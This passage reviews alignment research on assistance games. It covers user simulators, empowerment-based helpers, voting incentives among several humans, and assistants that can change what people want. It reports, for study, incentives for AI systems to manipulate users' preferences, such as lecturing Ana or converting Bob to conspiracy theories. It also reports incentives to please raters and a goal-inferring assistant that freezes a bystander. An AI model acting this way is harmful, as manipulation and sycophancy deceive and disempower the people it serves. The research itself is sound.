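Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how the rest of such a game could work. The messages are the actions, the conversation so far is the state, and θ is a description of what the user wants. A language model plays the user, perhaps after training on real conversations. The assistant is rewarded for the outcome of the whole conversation, so it has an incentive to ask questions when the first message doesn't fully specify what the user wants.

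Several groups have since trained assistants in roughly this way. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the rest of the conversation and rewards a reply according to how it affects that conversation and the user's overall goal. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions before another system starts a long research task. It treats the user's full intention as the hidden state of a POMDP.

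*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the human model matters. A language model summarised what the user wanted in each of many real conversations. A simulated user was given this summary and talked to an assistant that did not see it. Two other models, given both the summary and the conversation, scored the assistant from 0 to 10. Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then compared each copy with the original on a benchmark of real requests not used in training.

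| Simulated user during training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model told to act as a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, but opening with a real user's message | 59.9% | |
| Language model with varied personalities | 61.3% | |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 75.0% | |

In the human study, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They saw no clear improvement in the assistant that had trained with a role-playing model. On the benchmark, using a more capable model to play the user did not help significantly, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal therefore needs real conversations.

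Training with the simplest role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned user, the same assistant scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. Training had brought it closer to a best response to the simplest user, but that user was unlike the people it would assist. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) likewise warns that simulated users tend to be too cooperative, which makes assistants look better in tests than they are.

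Making simulated users less cooperative does not fully solve the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained assistants with users who left out information that the reward depended on. None of its training schedules worked better for such users than training with users who gave more information.

The hidden goals are also hard to obtain. *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that chat logs record what users say but generally not why they say it. Suh and colleagues' summaries are therefore guesses about θ, and an assistant rewarded for satisfying them inherits any errors. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) avoids this by starting with a complete specification and withholding parts of it from the assistant. This makes the true goal known, but requires someone to write the full specification first.

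*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead gets the reward from the simulated user, which is trained to evaluate the assistant as well as talk to it. Assistants trained this way improved on the model they started from. But rewarding an assistant for satisfying the user gives it the same incentive to please the user as RLHF does, so this approach loses the main protection that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped for.

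None of these experiments shows that assistance games could replace RLHF. Suh and colleagues, for instance, started with a model already trained in the usual way to follow instructions, and their training made little difference to its accuracy in mathematics and programming. It helped most with creative writing and similar tasks, where success depends more on finding out what the user wants.

### What training selects for

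Shah's more basic reason for not working on algorithms of this kind is that networks can score equally well whether or not they reason about uncertain preferences as the theory describes, and nobody knows how to choose between them. Two such networks could behave differently in a new situation, like the two systems that bake the same pies in training but differ in a new kitchen. Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning and search.

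One reply is that AssistanceZero's designers built in a belief about the blueprint and a search that plans with it, rather than leaving everything to training. Anyone can inspect that belief while the assistant is playing. But the assistant did equally well when it skipped the search and followed its action probabilities, and its actions then need not agree with the belief. Keeping the search on makes the actions depend on the belief again. This is practical in Minecraft, where an ordinary graphics card can run about 20 simulations per action in real time.

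Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build more of the reasoning into REVOIR by giving it a rule for when to ask a question, which makes it act on its uncertainty. Its guesses about what the user wants still come from a trained language model, so it can fail if that model never produces the right guess.

Defenders of assistance games also argue that any sufficiently capable system will have to track its own uncertainty to act sensibly. The Minecraft results give this some support. No fixed routine suits 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, and the assistant became useless without memory, so it must have been using the human's actions to work out what to build. But it only had to be uncertain about which house the human wanted, and a system can do that very well without allowing for the possibility that the human doesn't want a house.

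Researchers can at least try to measure what a trained assistant believes. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), the assistant ranks possible versions of the user's task after every turn, so researchers can track how the conversation changes its belief. But the ranking is an extra output for evaluation, and the assistant may not base its questions on it.

Shah also pointed out that assistance-game algorithms need explicit probability distributions over huge sets of possible reward functions, and that no good methods for this existed. AssistanceZero solves this for blueprints because it can predict each position separately. What someone wants from a conversation is harder to split into separate predictions, so systems like REVOIR work with a short list of guesses.

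### Helping without inferring goals

An assistant can also try to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions influence what happens next, instead of inferring her goals. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", proposes this because goal inference has two known problems: people may not act as the assistant's model of them predicts, and the assistant's list of possible goals may leave out the right one.

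Mathematically, empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the future state,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H is entropy in bits. The original definition takes the highest value over all the ways she could choose her actions, while "effective" empowerment uses the way she actually chooses. Suppose the cook is equally likely to open any of four cupboards, and each gives her a different ingredient. Her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the cupboards, she gets one of two ingredients with probability ¼ each and nothing with probability ½, so it falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would move the boxes without needing to know what she wants to cook.

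But it would not fetch the cherries, and *AvE* acknowledges that the method cannot outperform an assistant that knows the goal. Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. If the cook asks for help locking away the biscuits so that she won't eat them, the assistant has a reason to refuse. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a way to estimate empowerment in more complex environments and identifies goals like this one as the main safety risk.

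In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. When a programmer types something predictable, her choice has little influence on the finished program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real decision to make. To create training examples, they took the longest continuation of a program that had a probability above 2^(−η) under a language model, where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.32, the probability must be above 0.80. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three have a joint probability of 0.85 and all four have 0.42, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

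One model trained this way more than doubled the share of problems that a simulated programmer solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to program with two assistants, without telling them which was which. The baseline assistant was the same language model without this training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empowerment assistant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
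| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, although over 90% of its suggestions were still unwanted. The method depends on which steps a language model can predict, so it still rests partly on assumptions about what people want. Its rule of acting only on predictable steps resembles that of the pretrained Minecraft assistant, which built just 2.3% of the house. This rule is probably most useful when much of the work is routine.

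Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, where the person's empowerment stands in for her unknown reward. This framing makes the weakness clear, because the assistant is certain of a substitute objective that may be wrong. It also leaves open whose empowerment counts.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grid worlds with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and pursue her goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

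| What the assistant can do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed clearly only for the more powerful assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to interfere. When they trained an assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, and was not significantly affected in the rest. But the user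 reached significantly fewer of her goals.

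## Several people, or preferences that change

A household robot usually serves more than one person, and people change their minds, sometimes because of what the robot does. The models so far mostly leave out both facts.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a game with N humans and one robot. Each human has her own reward function, which the robot cannot see. The robot watches the humans act, then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N. Each human cares only about her own reward, so she and the robot no longer share a goal, and she may have a reason to mislead it.

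### Why people misreport

Suppose three housemates share one pie, with these invented rewards:

| | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each of them reaches for one fruit. The robot bakes the pie that most people reached for and breaks ties at random. If everyone is honest, there is a three-way tie and Ana expects (0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33. If she reaches for blueberries instead, blueberry wins and she gets 0.4. The group's expected total then falls from 1.0 to 0.9. An apple pie would have given a total of 1.2.

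A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people can have any preferences at all, every rule for making a joint decision without chance has at least one of three features: one person always decides, only two outcomes are possible, or someone's best move sometimes depends on what the others do. In 1978 he extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply both versions to robots that learn from demonstrations, because a demonstration that has little effect of its own works like a vote.

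Some learning methods also give people a reason to exaggerate. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, makes the robot match the average of the demonstrations it has seen. Suppose the housemates show the robot how much sugar they like, and Ana pours 40 grams, Ben 50 and Chloe 60, for an average of 50. Chloe can get the 60 grams she wants by pouring 90 instead, because the average of 40, 50 and 90 is 60. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can find the most effective misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't hard enough to prevent this kind of manipulation. They compare the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and within 24 hours it was making racist comments.

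### Making lies expensive

Ana's lie costs her nothing because she does not have to eat what she reaches for. Suppose instead that each housemate first bakes a pie for herself with the fruit she picks, and that this pie matters β times as much to her as the robot's. She then chooses her demonstration τᵢ to maximise

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[ Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N)) ],

where g is the robot's rule for turning demonstrations into an action. With β = 1, honesty earns Ana 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and lying earns her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

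Fickinger and colleagues proved that if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, honesty is always best when β > M, whatever rule the robot uses. For a single choice, the reason is simple: a dishonest demonstration loses at least β and can gain at most M. (If rewards add up over several steps, a lie can gain more, so this argument needs a larger β.) When rewards can be fractions, the condition becomes

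β > M / γ,

where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and her next best. For the housemates, M is 0.7 and γ is 0.2, so any β above 3.5 is enough for every possible rule. Under the voting rule above, Ana is already honest once β exceeds one third.

A β that is too small for the guarantee can still help. With three voters and three options, a person has a reason to lie in some situations if she values her second choice at more than 1/3. This holds for one third of all the ways to divide a total value of 1 among the options. With β = 1, she has a reason to lie only if twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her first by more than 1/3, which holds for one ninth of them.

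Repeated demonstrations have the same effect. If each person demonstrates T times before the robot acts once, and the robot counts her most frequent choice as her vote, honesty is best when T > 2C/ε, where C is an upper limit on the rewards and ε is the smallest gap between a first and a second choice. The factor of 2 appears because she can change her vote by lying only about half the time. Each housemate would need to give eight demonstrations.

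These conditions are hard to meet when the robot does most of the work. In the paperclip game, the human made two items and the robot made 90, so β was about 1/45. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid-world simulation, a strategic human became honest only when β was above 100. An AI system that serves millions of people using a few ratings from each is therefore close to the worst case.

### When honest choices are not enough

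Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not show a robot which option is best for the group. Suppose two people value three pies at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle pie has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. A robot that sees only their favourites will bake one of those, for a total of 0.6, which is 0.2 less than the best it could do. With a single person who always picks her favourite, the robot could avoid this loss by copying her choice.

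Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a method that reveals each person's whole ranking. The robot lets each person choose repeatedly but grants each choice only once. A person's first choice gets 1 point, her second 1/2, her third 1/3 and so on. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to its points. With *m* options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this method achieves on average. But rankings do not show how strongly people feel. In the two-person example, the middle pie gets 1 point and the others 4/3 each, so the robot bakes it only 30% of the time, slightly less often than if it chose at random.

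Later work has looked for better compromises between honesty and total reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of one existing training method almost worthless. It also proves that with *k* raters, any method that never rewards lying may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best total, or 1% with 100 raters. The paper proposes a method that uses medians instead of averages. In the sugar example, the median is 50 grams whether Chloe pours 60 or 90. If the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, this method gives raters little reason to lie, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

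Gibbard's theorem still allows honest votes between two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact by splitting a system's behaviour into many two-way decisions. It summarises the system by an impact vector ψ, which records how the system's decisions change each relevant feature on average, compared with choosing at random. If person *n* gives these features the weights θₙ, her welfare is θₙ · ψ. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because welfare adds up across decisions and only the direction of each vote counts. Picking one person at random and following her preferences also gives nobody a reason to lie, but the housemates would then get an average total of 1.0 instead of the 1.2 from apple pie.

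### Preferences that the assistant can change

In the assistive bandit, the human's underlying tastes stayed the same, and in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* they could change, but not in response to the assistant. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an assistant whose actions can change θ. Their dynamic reward MDP has transitions

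T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can alter both the world and the way the person judges it. They assume that the assistant knows all the possible reward functions and how they change. Any remaining difficulty therefore comes from deciding what the assistant should maximise, not from uncertainty about θ.

Suppose Ana lives alone and has given up sugar. Her robot makes dessert tonight and tomorrow. It can serve fruit both nights, which leaves her tastes unchanged. It can serve pie both nights, and she will have grown fond of pie by tomorrow. Or it can lecture her tonight on how pointless her diet is and serve pie tomorrow. She would hate the lecture, but by tomorrow it would have convinced her completely.

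| Plan | Judged by her preferences tonight | Each evening judged by her preferences at the time | Judged by her preferences tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, then fruit | 5 + 5 = **10** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Pie, then pie | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 8 = **11** | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Lecture, then pie | −4 + 3 = −1 | −4 + 10 = 6 | 8 + 10 = **18** |

A robot that maximises her present reward function serves fruit. One that maximises the sum of her rewards as she experiences them serves pie, and one that maximises her final judgement gives the lecture. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the assistant doing nothing. If serving fruit counts as doing nothing, both the summed and the final objective create that incentive here.

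Using Ana's present preferences is not a general solution. If she already loved pie because of last week's lecture, the robot would try to keep her loving it, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. This objective can even reward the robot for changing her preferences. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

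Altogether, they compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards influence |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | lock-in, and sometimes influence |
| Natural shifts | that of the person she would have become without the assistant | can still reward influence |
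| Constrained real-time | the person's at each moment, but the assistant must not change how her preferences develop | may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | the person's now, ignoring later steps | can reward clickbait |
| Privileged | a reward function chosen as the correct one | someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every reward function she could come to have | may allow nothing except inaction |

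Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward when raters judge an answer after reading it.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust only later, so a system that plans a short way ahead still has a reason to use it. Planning further ahead creates other incentives. For problems in which one action can permanently change a person's reward function, Carroll and colleagues proved that maximising real-time reward over a long enough period favours influencing the person if the changed person can get a higher average reward than the unchanged one.

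ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. In the dessert example, the robot could serve only fruit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that such caution makes alignment trivial unless one adds a way to evaluate changes in preferences. It treats influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself.

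Mathematics alone cannot supply that evaluation. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first, he rates being left alone at 10 and the conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, real-time reward favours converting him, since that totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone totals 3 × 10 = 30. In another example, Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. Yet the two examples have the same numbers and transitions, so any objective that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike.

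### Are values a reward function at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection. A reward function represents how much someone prefers one thing to another, but people usually form preferences for reasons, using concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. A system that learns only the resulting preferences may be unable to extend them to a new situation. A reward that depends only on the present state also cannot represent the value of keeping a promise, unless the state records that someone made it.

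Using a single number also means that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may prefer neither without considering them equal. If she did consider them equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would be enough to make her prefer it, but it may well not be.

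Defenders of assistance games can reply that θ could include moral principles, concern for other people or a wish to change, as well as tastes. The state can also record promises. For Carroll and colleagues, θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects her judgement, including beliefs and emotions. They also proved that once someone has chosen a numerical objective for whole histories, an ordinary MDP can represent it by putting the entire history into the state and giving the whole reward at the end.

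This answers the point about promises but not the one about options that cannot be ranked, because the objective is still a single number. The proof also doesn't determine which objective to choose. One could add θ to the state and write a single reward function for the enlarged state, but that function would still have to specify whether to count Ana's preferences tonight or her preferences tomorrow. The most natural choice is to judge each evening by her preferences at the time, which brings back the incentive to serve her pie.

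A richer θ is also harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, or she may value only this exact sequence of purchases. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, her behaviour alone cannot rule out the strange explanation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Their objection matters most for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over many years. They propose training such an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising its user's preferences. It would remain uncertain about what she wants, admit when options cannot be compared, let her values develop without manipulating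 her, and refuse to harm others. Two later papers continue this work: *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick models of value" for both AI systems and institutions.

One could treat these standards as θ and keep the mathematics of assistance games, but no single user would know θ, because the standards would have to come from agreement among everyone they affect. Adding up preferences is not always a good substitute for that agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, so a system that adds up their answers would provide the stories, whereas one that follows agreed standards might give the copyright holders a veto.
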